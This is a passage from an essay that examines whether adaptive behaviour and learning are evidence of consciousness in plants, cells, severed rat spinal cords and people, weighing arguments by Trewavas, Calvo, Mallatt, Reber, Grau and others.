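Washburn took the opposite approach. In a 1918 review of her textbook, the philosopher Grace de Laguna observed that Washburn selected and arranged facts about behaviour as evidence from which to deduce the animal mind. Watson compared this approach to judging all research on evolution by what it contributed to understanding human origins. He said that a biologist who studies how mice inherit coat colour doesn't have to justify the work by its bearing on people.

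Loeb's book on the brain also contributed to this change, even though it included a criterion of consciousness. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner recalls that when he was a student, a biology professor gave him the book and Pavlov's *Conditioned Reflexes*.

Watson gave a good reason for studying learning without first settling which animals are conscious. His reason does not show that the question of consciousness is meaningless or that learning is no evidence about it. A cook can't find out whether a crab suffers in boiling water from a curve showing how quickly crabs learn, but her question may still matter a great deal.

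Watson's claim that consciousness makes no difference to the problems of behaviour is also an assumption. If some kinds of learning were possible only for a conscious animal, knowing whether a rat was conscious would help predict what it could learn. Bronfman and colleagues (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, returned to the connection between learning and consciousness that Watson had wanted psychologists to drop.

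## Do adaptive responses show that a plant or a cell is conscious?

Romanes thought useful movements might all be reflexes, so he looked for learning before crediting an animal with a mind. Some defenders of plant and cell consciousness are less strict. They cite learning experiments when the results seem favourable, but most of their examples are of organisms responding to their surroundings in complicated and useful ways.

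Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021), in *Consciousness and cognition in plants*, describe many adaptive responses in plants. Dodder, a parasitic vine, finds its hosts by the chemicals they give off, and prefers tomato to wheat when it can reach both. *Arabidopsis* produces toxins in response to the vibrations of a chewing caterpillar, which it can tell apart from those of wind or insect song. Its roots turn upwards before they reach a layer of very salty jelly. One kind of evening primrose makes sweeter nectar after exposure to sounds at the frequency of a flying bee.

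Critics mostly accept that plants do such things. They deny that any of it is good evidence that a plant feels.

### The argument from behaviour

In 2020, Trewavas, František Baluška, Stefano Mancuso and Paco Calvo argued that plants are conscious because they sense changes around them, combine this information and act on it to achieve goals. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Plants detect changes in their surroundings and respond in ways that improve their chances of survival.
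2. To do this, they combine several kinds of information, choose between possible responses and pursue goals.
3. An organism that does these things is aware of its surroundings and acts with a purpose.
4. Anything that is aware of its surroundings and acts with a purpose is conscious.
5. Plants are therefore conscious.

The answer depends on what "aware" and "purposeful" mean. In *Debunking a myth*, Jon Mallatt and his co-authors examine 12 claims about plant consciousness. They accept describing consciousness in terms of awareness and purposeful behaviour, but only if "aware" means that the organism feels something and "purposeful" means that it acts voluntarily. Nobody has shown that plants are aware or purposeful in these senses. If "aware" only means that the plant detects things, plants are certainly aware, but it doesn't follow that they are conscious.

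Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023), in *Plant sentience?*, draw a much weaker conclusion. They think plants are excluded from debates about sentience because people believe plant behaviour is hardwired and underestimate the electrical signals inside plants. They argue that the evidence is against both views, so scientists should take the hypothesis that plants are sentient seriously and investigate it as rigorously as they do in animals. Someone who thought there was only a one in 50 chance that plants feel could agree. The journal *Animal Sentience* published the article with 30 commentaries, many of them critical, and a reply.

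The psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant cell biologist Baluška make the strongest claim. *The CBC theory and its entailments* (Reber, Miller and colleagues, 2023) holds that every living organism is conscious and that nothing else is. On this "cellular basis of consciousness" (CBC) view, even a bacterium is aware of itself and has experiences that are good or bad for it. Their main reason is that bacteria seem to learn, remember, navigate, make decisions and cooperate, and they think it "simply inconceivable" that "dumb" genetic mechanisms could produce all these abilities. They add that evolution rarely discards a useful trait, so plants and animals must have inherited consciousness from the first cells.

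Reber and his co-authors also have an argument that doesn't depend on behaviour. If birds, say, were the first conscious animals, we would have to explain how feeling appeared in them when their ancestors had none. Reber and his co-authors avoid this problem by supposing that consciousness is as old as life, but they admit that they then have to explain how it arose in the first cells. That may not be easier than explaining how it arose in animals with brains.

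### Responses that every organism makes

All living things receive signals, process them and respond in ways that help them survive. If only some living things are conscious, such responses can't distinguish the conscious ones from the rest. *Debunking a myth* makes this objection to the 2020 argument. Yerkes had the same difficulty with learning as a criterion.

Some adaptive responses in the human body are not felt by anyone. After a meal, the pancreas releases insulin in an amount that depends on blood sugar and on signals from the gut and nerves. This response is useful and combines several kinds of information, but the person isn't aware of it, and hardly anyone believes that the pancreas is aware of it either.

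Reber and Baluška can reply that every organism is conscious, so they don't need a feature that separates conscious organisms from others. This is consistent, but it makes it hard for them to use behaviour as evidence. To find out whether adaptive responses tend to go with consciousness, we would want to compare conscious organisms with unconscious ones, and on their view there are no unconscious ones.

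*Debunking a myth* also argues that human consciousness depends on the brain in a way it doesn't depend on other cells. A man who loses a leg loses billions of cells but is no less conscious, whereas a small injury to his brainstem may put him in a coma. Reber has suggested that when the nervous system evolved, the body's other cells transferred some of their consciousness to it and kept some. Mallatt and his co-authors call this probably untestable, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it.

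Their own objection is also weaker than it looks, because the man being no less conscious without his leg doesn't show whether the cells in the leg had experiences of their own. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, repeat a related criticism, that the nervous system couldn't carry out unconscious processes such as reflexes if each nerve cell were conscious. But a process could be unconscious for the person even if the cells involved felt something.

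These examples are more of a problem for the claim that whole plants are conscious. If a person doesn't share in whatever the cells of the leg feel, then a body made of conscious cells isn't necessarily conscious itself. *Cognition is not evidence of sentience* (Bennett, 2023) describes plants as similar to colonies, with no central processor and each organ handling information locally. So even if Reber is right about cells, an oak might not feel anything, just as a crowd doesn't feel anything itself although the people in it do.

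### Goals without foresight

A plant that bends towards a window has a goal in the sense that its growth tends towards a useful result. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defined goal-directed behaviour similarly, as movement towards an adaptive endpoint controlled by an evolved and usually genetic program. *Debunking a myth* points out that many unconscious processes in the body are goal-directed in Mayr's sense, so goal-directedness can't show that a plant is conscious.

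ten Cate (2023), in *Plant sentience*, explains the same problem with an example from Niko Tinbergen's research on gulls. Black-headed gulls remove the broken eggshells from their nests after their chicks hatch. Tinbergen and his co-workers showed that the white insides of the shells attract predators, so removing them helps the chicks survive. But this doesn't mean that a gull removes a shell *because* it foresees a predator. To find out what makes the gull act, Tinbergen varied the colour, size and shape of the shells and recorded which ones it removed.

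Ten Cate argues that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo confuse these two kinds of explanation. They describe a bean shoot that misses a nearby pole, straightens out and "tries again", and suggest that the plant controls its movement to attain a specific goal. If this is meant to explain what causes the movement, it already assumes that the bean has something like an intention. A causal explanation would identify what the shoot detects and how this changes its growth.

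Segundo-Ortin and Calvo might answer that the bean adjusts to failure, which a simple reflex wouldn't do. But a shoot that always grows in a wide circle until it touches something will also make another pass after missing a pole. An experimenter could test whether the shoot is doing more than circling by moving the pole partway through a swing. If the shoot then changed course before touching anything, it would have to be detecting the pole at a distance. The experimenter would still not know whether the shoot felt anything.

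*Debunking a myth* proposes a stricter test, in which behaviour indicates consciousness if the organism can reach a goal when there is no trail of stimuli to follow. The paper argues that plants only follow such trails, as a root follows moisture. Its example of behaviour that passes the test is an experiment on jumping spiders. From the top of a cylinder, each spider could see two perches, one with prey on it. The spider had to climb down to the ground, where it couldn't see the prey, and choose between two bent poles that led to the perches. The prey was sealed in clear plastic, so the spider couldn't smell it. The spiders chose the right pole more often than the wrong one, usually two to four times as often.

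This is good evidence that spiders can plan a route, and nobody has found anything like it in plants. But it isn't clear why planning a route should require feeling, since a car's navigation system also plans routes to places it can't detect. Mallatt and his co-authors criticise others for treating complex behaviour as a sign of consciousness, so they need to give a reason to think this kind of behaviour is different.

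Plants also don't always need a present stimulus to follow. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turn during the night to face where the sun will rise, when there is no sunlight to track. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report that the leaves can keep doing this for several days without being able to track the sun. However, an internal clock and some trace of where the sun used to rise could explain this, and an alarm clock can also go off before sunrise without feeling anything.

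### Neither hardwired nor sentient

In their commentary on the 2023 article, Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues object that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo begin with a false choice between hardwired and sentient plants. Much of physiology is neither hardwired nor sentient. For example, a cell that habituates by accumulating an inhibitor changes its response because of what has happened to it, but this explanation does not require the cell to feel anything.

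Segundo-Ortin and Calvo mainly argue that people dismiss plant sentience because they think plants are hardwired. If plants are flexible, that is no longer a good reason to dismiss it, but removing an objection to a hypothesis is not in itself evidence for it. Similarly, if the police discover that a man wasn't abroad on the night of a burglary, they may suspect him again, but they don't yet have any evidence that he did it.

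The objection is more damaging to Reber and colleagues, who rely on the claim that mechanisms without feeling couldn't produce what bacteria do. They consider it improbable that learning, perception and cooperation each evolved separately. But even a sentient bacterium would need separate mechanisms, such as one molecule to detect sugar and others to drive its tail.

Robinson and colleagues answer by describing the mechanisms behind bacterial behaviour. Many bacterial sensors change the activity of genes through two chemical steps, and most of these pathways operate independently. Bacteria also have a brief "memory" that helps them swim towards food by letting them compare a chemical's present concentration with its concentration a moment ago. But a few reactions and fairly simple equations can account for this.

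Some bacteria also seem to anticipate events. If a change in temperature often comes with a change in oxygen, bacteria may respond to the temperature change as if they expected the oxygen change. Robinson and colleagues explain that natural selection can favour mutations that happen to link the two responses. In that case, the individual bacterium inherited the link rather than learning it.

Reber and colleagues also give an example that counts against their own argument. They reject integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. They do so partly because the theory implies that a camera would become conscious if connected to the sensors and feedback systems of a self-driving car, which they think is absurd. But a self-driving car detects obstacles, finds its way and chooses between routes. If it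 can do this without feeling anything, it is at least conceivable that a bacterium can find its way without feeling anything too.

### How a cell finds its way through a maze

Some defenders of cell consciousness appeal to cells that find their way through mazes. *Debunking a myth* describes a study in which Luke Tweedy and his co-authors found a simpler explanation for the cells' correct turns than supposing that they know, in some sense, what lies around the corner.

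Social amoebae and human cancer cells both move towards certain chemicals. Researchers often imagine that such a cell follows an existing chemical gradient, as a person might follow the smell of cooking to a kitchen. This method works badly in a maze. In a computer model in *"Self-Assisted" Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments*, the signal spreads through the walls, so a cell that follows it exactly can get stuck in a corner or a dead end.

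But the cells that Tweedy studied also break down the chemical. This lowers its concentration around them and creates a gradient, even if the chemical was evenly spread at first. The cells move to where there is more of it and break that down too, so the gradient moves with them.

This can guide a cell at a junction. Suppose that one corridor is ten millimetres long and ends in a well that keeps the concentration at 100 units, and the other is a dead end. If the cells did nothing, the chemical would spread until the concentration was 100 units everywhere, and a cell at the junction would have nothing to guide it.

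Now suppose the cells break down the chemical fast enough to keep the concentration at the junction at 20. More keeps arriving from the well, so along that corridor the concentration settles into a steady slope of

(100 − 20) / 10 = 8 units per millimetre.

Nothing replaces the chemical that leaks out of the dead end, so the concentration there also falls to 20 and the slope disappears. A cell that simply moves towards higher concentrations will turn towards the well. The chemical gradient already differs between the two corridors, so the cell doesn't need to know anything about them. A long dead end takes longer to empty, so a cell that arrives early might still enter it.

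Breaking down the chemical also lets cells travel further. Tweedy and Insall (2020), in *Self-Generated Gradients Yield Exceptionally Robust Steering Cues*, explain that cells can't detect a gradient if the chemical is too dilute, or if there is so much that it occupies all their receptors. Breaking the chemical down keeps it within the range they can detect.

Earlier work also supports this explanation. Tweedy, Knecht and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Generated Chemoattractant Gradients*, used simulations and experiments to study groups of moving cells. They found that the cells at the front moved in a definite direction but those behind them did not. If each cell knew where the source was, we would expect the ones behind to head for it too. On the chemical explanation, the cells behind lack direction because the leading cells have already removed the attractant that would have guided them.

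A defender of cell consciousness can reply that the explanation applies only to certain cells, and that other organisms may solve mazes differently. This is true, but it is a reason to investigate the other cases, not to assume that they involve consciousness.

The other reply is that a mechanism doesn't rule out feeling. Reber and his co-authors expect consciousness to depend on mechanisms in the cell, such as its membrane and internal skeleton, and human feelings presumably depend on mechanisms too. Robinson and colleagues go too far when they say that the equations for bacterial navigation leave "no place for consciousness". If scientists could describe every reaction in a human brain with equations, we wouldn't conclude that people feel nothing. Tweedy's work shows that solving a maze is not good evidence of consciousness, but it doesn't show that the cells are unconscious.

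### Electrical signals and anaesthetics

The argument from behaviour is stronger if the behaviour is produced by mechanisms similar to those in sentient creatures. Dołȩga, Siekierski and Cleeremans (2023) argue that a case for plant sentience would need both similar behaviour and mechanisms that do the same job. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo suggest that the electrical signals that travel through a plant's vessels might be such a mechanism.

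*Debunking a myth* accepts that the phloem, the tissue that carries sugars around a plant, conducts electrical signals. But wound signals travel at about a millimetre per second. Even the slow nerve signals that follow an injury in people travel at least 500 times faster. After one wound signal, a plant needs ten minutes to several hours before it can produce another.

Many researchers think that consciousness in animals depends on electrical signals going back and forth between regions of the brain. Nobody has recorded such signals between parts of a plant. This is a better reason to doubt that plants are conscious than their slowness, since an organism that lives slowly might also feel slowly.

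Calvo and others have suggested that links between strands of phloem form a network that could support consciousness. The paper also points out that young seedlings don't have these links, yet they do many of the things that mature plants do. If a seedling can do something without the network, the same behaviour in an older plant isn't evidence that the network has made it conscious.

Trewavas (2021) replies in *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* that consciousness may not require nerves. Reber rejects integrated information theory, but Trewavas relies on it because it doesn't specify what a conscious system has to be made of. He suggests that integrated information is located in the meristems, the growing regions at the tips of roots and shoots. If a meristem is cut in half lengthwise, neither half works until it has regenerated, which he says is what we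 should expect of integrated information. But a bicycle also stops working when it is cut in half, so this can't be much evidence of consciousness, even if the theory is right.

Another argument for plant consciousness is that anaesthetics reversibly stop plants from responding. Reber and colleagues ask why a species that feels no pain should be sensitive to compounds that block pain, and why plants should produce such compounds when they are wounded.

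Robinson and colleagues answer that anaesthetics act on parts of the cell that plants and animals share, such as the channels that let charged particles through a membrane, so they would affect a plant whether or not it felt anything. Robinson and colleagues also deny that plants dose themselves with chemicals such as cocaine and nicotine. A plant keeps these chemicals sealed away from its living tissue until an animal breaks the cells open and releases them, and they protect the plant by affecting the animal.

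In a passage that Bennett quotes, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo say only that anaesthetics might shut down plant sentience as well as plant behaviour. But an anaesthetised plant would stop moving whether or not it had been sentient, so the experiment doesn't help us decide whether plants are sentient.

### From cognition to sentience

Bennett, who studies how plants detect their surroundings, says that even if plants make decisions and anticipate the future, this isn't evidence that they are sentient. He is undecided about whether to call it cognition. He summarises his opponents' reasoning as "because X exists, we cannot rule out that Y exists". He quotes Segundo-Ortin and Calvo as arguing that plants have many abilities once attributed only to animals, so there is "no reason to assume" that plants can't be sentient too.

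Bennett is right that this argument is weak, but he is wrong to claim that no amount of evidence for cognition could be evidence for sentience because the two are fundamentally different. One thing can be evidence of another that is different from it, as a fever is of an infection.

A narrower version of his objection is stronger. Many biologists use the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's definition of cognition, which covers the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information. As ten Cate observes, a simple response to a single stimulus may count as cognitive under this definition. If "cognition" covers so much, all of it is very unlikely to require feeling. We would need to know which kind of cognition a plant has, and why that particular kind makes feeling more probable.

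Segundo-Ortin and Calvo infer plant cognition from behaviour that is adaptive, flexible, anticipatory and goal-directed. Ten Cate objects that being adaptive can't distinguish cognition from other evolved traits. The other three requirements exclude some behaviour, but none of them concerns feeling.

Reber and colleagues treat terms such as "cognition", "consciousness" and "sentience" as loose synonyms. They think this prevents pointless arguments about definitions. But a critic who agrees that a bacterium processes information, and so has cognition in Shettleworth's sense, would then seem to have agreed that it feels. No experiment would be needed to show that an organism with cognition also feels, which is a good reason to keep the terms separate here.

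### Double standards

In their reply to the commentaries, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo warn against double standards. If an octopus avoids a place where it was hurt, many scientists take this as a reason to think it may feel pain, but they may call a plant's defensive response to injury a mechanism. A defender of plant consciousness can fairly ask what justifies the difference.

Birch (2023), in *Disentangling sentience from developmental plasticity*, argues that scientists should apply the same standards to plants and animals, and that these standards don't support the case for plant sentience. A developing animal embryo also responds flexibly to its circumstances, and biologists may speak of the "decisions" its cells make. They don't regard this as evidence that the embryo is sentient, because sentience is a result of development and doesn't guide it. Most plant behaviour is growth, so it resembles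 the development of an embryo more than the behaviour of an octopus. Octopuses also meet criteria for pain that researchers first developed to study mammals.

This answer works for most of the examples at the start of this section, such as the dodder growing towards a tomato. It doesn't cover every case, since a sensitive plant can fold its leaves without growing. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo could also reply that growth does for a plant what movement does for an animal, and that a plant grows throughout its life. That is a reason to compare growth with movement, but it doesn't show that they have the same cause, because different processes can serve the same function.

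People may also be biased in favour of behaviour that looks familiar. They notice a dog running away more readily than a root changing direction over several hours, and may be more inclined to think that the dog feels something. In his 2020 letter *Experiment Rather Than Define*, the philosopher Chauncey Maher finds a similar bias in the scientific arguments. Taiz and his co-authors had relied on criteria for consciousness that Todd Feinberg and Mallatt developed by surveying only animals. Maher objects that they therefore assumed from the start that only animals are conscious.

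Calvo and Trewavas make the same complaint in a letter printed alongside Maher's, saying it is circular to use an animal-centred definition of consciousness to show that plants aren't conscious. They also deny having claimed that time-lapse films of moving plants are evidence of consciousness. They think the films reveal patterns that people would otherwise miss.

Maher is right that a survey of animals can't prove that plants are unconscious. We have to start with people, though, because only they can tell us what they feel. Robinson and colleagues accept that starting there may bias us against creatures unlike ourselves, but say that without human experience we would have no direct knowledge of what sentience is. They suggest looking for signs of the simplest human experiences, leaving out abilities such as self-reflection. This reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because even our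 simplest experiences might depend on features that other conscious creatures lack.

Maher would prefer to stop arguing about definitions and see whether treating plants as conscious leads to productive research. It might, for example by encouraging somebody to design a better experiment on peas. But an assumption can be useful without being true. Biologists can make good predictions by imagining that genes "want" to copy themselves, without believing that genes want anything.

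### Replacing "consciousness" with "awareness"

Trewavas suggests avoiding the dispute by using "consciousness" only for people and "awareness" for all other organisms. He counts an organism as aware if it detects changes around it, assesses them and adjusts its behaviour. Researchers could then rank plants and animals by how complex their behaviour is and how many signals they can detect, without arguing about brains.

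Trewavas's main reason comes from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who wrote that the only way to find out whether something is conscious is to ask it. Trewavas points out that none of the animals Mallatt considers conscious can answer. This is a fair challenge, but the test is too strict, because a newborn baby can't answer either and few people would call its pain mere speculation. It is also too easy to pass, since somebody could teach a parrot to say "yes".

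Waddington found it hard to refute the philosopher A. N. Whitehead's argument that, because consciousness exists in us, something akin to it must exist in all entities. Trewavas adds that "all entities" includes plants. But it also includes inanimate objects such as gravel, so the argument gives no special reason to think that plants are conscious, and their behaviour is irrelevant to it.

"Awareness" could be a useful term for measuring behaviour. A researcher could compare the range of chemicals that a root and an insect can detect, and two researchers who disagreed about consciousness might agree on the results. The problem is that Trewavas then cites a psychological dictionary in which being conscious only requires being aware of the outside world, and says that plants can therefore "be described as conscious organisms". This also conflicts with his proposal to keep the word "conscious"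 for people.

"Awareness", like "experience", has a thin sense, which covers only what an organism does, and a full sense, which means something felt. Trewavas has defined it in the thin sense, but the dictionary's claim is plausible because we usually have the full sense in mind. His definition therefore changes the question. We can use it to judge how sensitive and flexible an organism is, but whether any of this is felt remains as uncertain as before.

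### Recent proposals

Pecere (2026) writes in *Plant cognition after Darwin* that people already disagreed over this issue in the nineteenth century, and that current debates still rely partly on ideas available since Darwin, such as the continuity of living things.

The claim that every cell is conscious still has supporters. *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness* (2026) presents consciousness as a fundamental attribute of life that began with the first cells, about 3.8 billion years ago.

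Other recent papers tie behaviour less closely to consciousness. *Plant emotion revisited*, also from 2026, takes the 12 claims that Mallatt and his co-authors rejected and reinterprets them as claims about a plant "emotion" that needn't be conscious. Most of their objections no longer apply, because the reinterpreted claims don't imply that plants feel. But "emotion" usually refers to something felt, so the new term may cause the same confusion as "awareness".

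*G. T. Fechner (1848)* revisits a nineteenth-century philosopher who believed that plants have souls. It suggests that cognition and consciousness may be distinct systems, and that plants might feel without higher cognition. If so, critics couldn't argue that plants are too simple to feel. But clever behaviour would also no longer be a reason to think that plants feel.

A 2025 paper, *A litmus test for plant consciousness*, proposes looking for patterns that would show that a plant's many cells act as a unified whole, since an oak might be more like a crowd than a person. It notes that ether stops a whole plant from responding without killing its cells, so researchers can compare the plant with and without ether. Such a test could show that the plant is unified when it is responsive. Concluding that this unity involves any feeling would still depend on the theory behind the test.

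### Doubt about confident denials

In a 2023 commentary, the neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund accepts that plants' behaviour is surprising, but argues that scientific methods can't determine which organisms are sentient. He thinks the attempt to find evidence in plants exposes a weakness in the science of animal consciousness generally. He made a similar objection about fish in 2017, arguing that the relevance of the large amount of information scientists had collected about their brains and behaviour depended entirely on a short list of "requirements for consciousness" that nobody could test.

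Romanes and Loeb also had no animals that they already knew to be unconscious on which to test their criteria. This is a problem both for anyone who argues that plants feel because they meet some behavioural criterion and for anyone who is certain that they don't because they fail to meet one. Taiz and his co-authors put the likelihood of plant consciousness at "effectively nil" because only vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses met Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria. But if nobody has been able to test those criteria, failing to meet them doesn't prove that plants are unconscious.

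Gutfreund's conclusion may be too sceptical. If behaviour and anatomy were no evidence of feeling, we would have no better reason to think that a dog feels than that a cactus does. Most people would reject this, because dogs resemble us in so many ways. Anyone who accepts resemblance as some evidence of feeling can reasonably think plants are much less likely to feel than dogs.

Critics also base their doubts on evidence about brains rather than behaviour. Robinson and colleagues point out that brain injuries can alter or remove human consciousness, and that electrically stimulating certain brain regions can produce sensations. This is strong evidence that consciousness depends on the brain in people and probably in similar animals. It makes consciousness without a brain less likely but doesn't rule it out, because all the evidence comes from creatures with brains.

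Mallatt and colleagues place the burden of proof on those who claim that plants are sentient, because the claim is extraordinary. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who should produce the evidence, but the failure of the argument from adaptive behaviour doesn't show that plants feel nothing.

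## Can learning happen without felt experience?

Romanes and Loeb took learning as a sign of consciousness, but neither showed that learning requires it. One clear case of learning without felt experience would show that learning doesn't guarantee experience, although learning could still be evidence of it.

For a clear case of learning without felt experience, we need a reason independent of the learning to believe that the learner felt nothing. If we conclude that a habituating snail felt nothing because habituation never involves feeling, we have assumed the answer.

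### Conditioning in a severed spinal cord

Romanes left open whether the legs of his man with the broken back could learn. James Grau, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, and his colleagues have studied this question in rats since about 1990.

The researchers cut through the rat's spinal cord in the upper back. The rat can still use its front legs, but its hind legs and tail no longer exchange signals with its brain. If the researchers then train the hind legs or tail and their response changes, the brain can't have produced the change.

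Grau and Joynes (2005), in *A Neural-Functionalist Approach to Learning*, describe a classical conditioning experiment of this kind in rats. The signal was a ten-second mild shock to one hind leg. During its last two seconds, the tail received a strong shock, which is known to make the tail less responsive to painful heat. The other hind leg received the same mild shock, but never with the tail shock. Each rat had 30 trials of each kind over about an hour.

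An hour later, the researchers heated the tail with a lamp and timed how long it took to flick away. The tail took longer to flick while they shocked the leg they had paired with the tail shock than while they shocked the other leg. The difference faded over repeated tests without the tail shock, as conditioned responses usually do. They had paired the left leg in some rats and the right leg in others, so a difference between the two legs can't explain the result.

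*Debunking a myth* calls learning by an isolated spinal cord the clearest demonstration that classical conditioning is not conscious, and says that the leg shock came to reduce the response to heat through training. But Robin Joynes and Grau found that the leg shock already reduced this response before training. When they repeated the leg shock 30 times by itself, the effect weakened, as in habituation. Pairing it with the tail shock prevented this, so the training preserved an existing effect rather than creating a new one. Similarly, a guard dog may stop barking at the doorbell if nobody ever comes in, but keep barking if a stranger always follows.

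Joynes and Grau tested this explanation, which they call protection from habituation, by giving other rats five times as many trials. The difference between the legs disappeared, because the paired shock eventually lost its effect too. If the cord had formed a new association, more training should have strengthened it or left it unchanged. Spacing the trials further apart, which usually strengthens an association, also removed the difference, because the cord habituated less to the unpaired shock.

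In their commentary *Pavlovian Conditioning Requires Ruling Out Nonassociative Factors to Claim Conditioning Occurred*, Reilly and Schachtman (2005) deny that this is classical conditioning. They think a conditioned animal typically comes to expect the second stimulus, and that experimenters should rule out protection from habituation. Grau and Joynes argue that such a strict standard would also exclude accepted examples of conditioning. For example, the touch that experimenters use to condition sea slugs makes the slugs react slightly even before training.

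This is partly a dispute about a word, but it affects what the experiment can show. If classical conditioning involves coming to expect something, the experiment on rats' spinal cords shows at most that a kind of learning simpler than conditioning can happen without consciousness.

Other experiments on the cord are closer to standard conditioning. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, describe experiments that the neurobiologist Richard Thompson began with his students. They stimulated one nerve in the leg weakly and then another more strongly, which made the leg bend. The weak stimulation came to produce a stronger bend than in animals that had received the two at separate times. Later work found no learning when the strong stimulation came first. The pea experiment lacked both controls. However, the weak stimulation had made the leg bend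 a little from the start, so a sceptic can still say that training strengthened an existing response.

### Learning to keep a leg raised

The same group also looked for operant conditioning. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the apparatus. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and an electrode taped to one paw. When the leg is down, the tip of the electrode touches salt water, completing a circuit that shocks a muscle in the leg. The shock makes the leg bend, which lifts the electrode out of the water and breaks the circuit. When the leg sinks again, the shock returns.

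Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, compared rats in this apparatus with a second group. Each rat in the second group received a shock whenever its partner in the first group did, whatever the position of its own leg. As training went on, the rats whose leg position controlled the shocks kept the leg up for longer and longer, but their partners did not, despite receiving the same shocks. When the researchers delayed the start and end of each shock by a tenth of a second, the first group didn't learn either, so learning depended on the timing of the shock relative to the leg's position.

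The researchers then gave both groups control over the shocks. The rats that had controlled them earlier learned faster than before, but their partners failed to learn. In later experiments, the partners also failed when the researchers tested the other hind leg, which had never received a shock.

Grau and colleagues compare this failure to learned helplessness, in which an animal that has been unable to escape shocks doesn't learn to escape them when escape becomes possible. If the isolated cord feels nothing, the same pattern of behaviour can occur without the despair that people often attribute to such an animal.

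*Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* reports that another laboratory has also found benefits from this training. But at least part of the memory turned out to be outside the cord. Grau and colleagues recount in their 2024 review that after they had trained rats for half an hour, the leg stayed up when they numbed the cord with an anaesthetic, cut the nerve to the leg, or removed the part of the cord that the learning depends on. It came down when they blocked the chemical that carries signals from nerve to muscle.

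Training had apparently strengthened the connection between the nerve and muscle. The researchers could make the leg stay up longer by stimulating the nerve and muscle together, with no input from the cord. The stronger connection can't be the whole explanation, because a change in one leg's muscle wouldn't explain why the yoked rats failed to learn with the other. But hardly anyone believes the junction between a nerve and a muscle feels anything. If a lasting change there counts as learning, it is a better example of learning without feeling than anything that happens in the cord.

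### Does the severed cord feel anything?

*Debunking a myth* openly adopts most scientists' view that the spinal cord isn't conscious. People whose spinal cords have been completely severed in the upper back say they feel nothing below the waist. The rat's brain also receives no signals from its hind legs through the cord, so the rat presumably doesn't feel the shocks.

This is good evidence about the rat but weaker evidence about the cord, because a patient can only report what reaches the brain. If the lower part of the cord had a pain of its own, the patient wouldn't know about it and would truthfully say that nothing hurt.

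A spinal injury seems very unlikely to leave a second subject that feels pain in the lower half of the body. The person remains fully conscious after such an injury, which suggests that the cord contributes little to consciousness by itself. But Reber and Baluška think every cell is conscious, so on their view Grau's experiments show only that conscious cells can learn.

The experiments therefore show that learning occurs without feeling only if the isolated cord doesn't feel, which we have to judge on other grounds. Someone who is 95% sure that the cord doesn't feel can be at most 95% sure that the raised leg is an example. Critics of plant consciousness who cite the spinal cord also have to assume that something without a brain can learn without feeling anything, which is much of what their opponents deny.

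### Unaware of what?

Most experiments on people don't avoid this problem, even though people can tell us what they noticed. These experiments test for something much narrower than the absence of felt experience.

A woman may hear a tone and feel a puff of air in her eye 60 times without realising that the tone predicts the puff. A man may be shown a picture of a face too briefly to notice it, but still see the coloured pattern that appears next and feel the shock that follows.

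Both of them are awake and have plenty of felt experience. If they learn, we can conclude that people can learn from a rule or picture without being conscious of it, but not that a creature that never felt anything could learn in the same way. Consciousness might be necessary for the learning even if consciousness of that particular rule or picture is not.

### Delay and trace conditioning

The best-known experiments on awareness of a rule pair a tone with a puff of air. After enough pairings, people blink at the tone before the puff arrives. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff comes, while in trace conditioning a short silence separates the two.

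Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared delay and trace conditioning in 1998. Their amnesic patients had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to remember facts and events. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* reports that these patients acquired delay conditioning at a normal rate but failed to acquire trace conditioning. Among healthy people, only those who could say afterwards how the tone and the puff were related acquired trace conditioning. Awareness seemed to make no difference to delay conditioning.

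Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning "requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge". The usual explanation is that the cerebellum can connect a tone and a puff of air that overlap, but the brain needs other regions to connect them when a silent gap separates them, as in trace conditioning. Some researchers have since looked for trace conditioning in animals as a possible sign of consciousness, although *Animal sentience* describes it as fairly weak evidence by itself.

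The results from amnesic patients don't show that trace conditioning requires awareness. Damage to the hippocampus might separately prevent them from linking the two stimuli across the silent gap and from remembering that the first predicts the second, even if the linking doesn't depend on the remembering.

The claim about delay conditioning has been more controversial. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, researchers broadly agree that awareness matters for trace conditioning, but several doubt that anyone has demonstrated unconscious conditioning of either kind. The psychologists Peter Lovibond and David Shanks are among Clark and Squire's main critics.

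People quickly notice when a single tone is always followed by a puff, so few remain unaware. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* describes an experiment with 166 people in which this relation was disguised. Those who noticed it were much more likely to show conditioned blinks, in both delay and trace conditioning. We would expect no such difference in delay conditioning if it were automatic and independent of what people know.

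The experiment isn't conclusive, because the conditioning might cause the awareness. People might work out the rule by noticing that they keep blinking at the tone. Some might also blink deliberately once they know the puff is coming. *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* reports that people can blink on request in a way that looks like a conditioned response. If aware participants did this, the results would make conditioning seem to depend on awareness more than it does.

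Clark and Squire's patients with amnesia may still be the best evidence for delay conditioning without knowledge of the rule, since they were conditioned normally despite their poor memory. But a patient could have noticed the rule during the session and forgotten it before being asked about it. The patients were also awake throughout, and presumably heard the tones and felt the air puffs.

### Fear of pictures that people don't see

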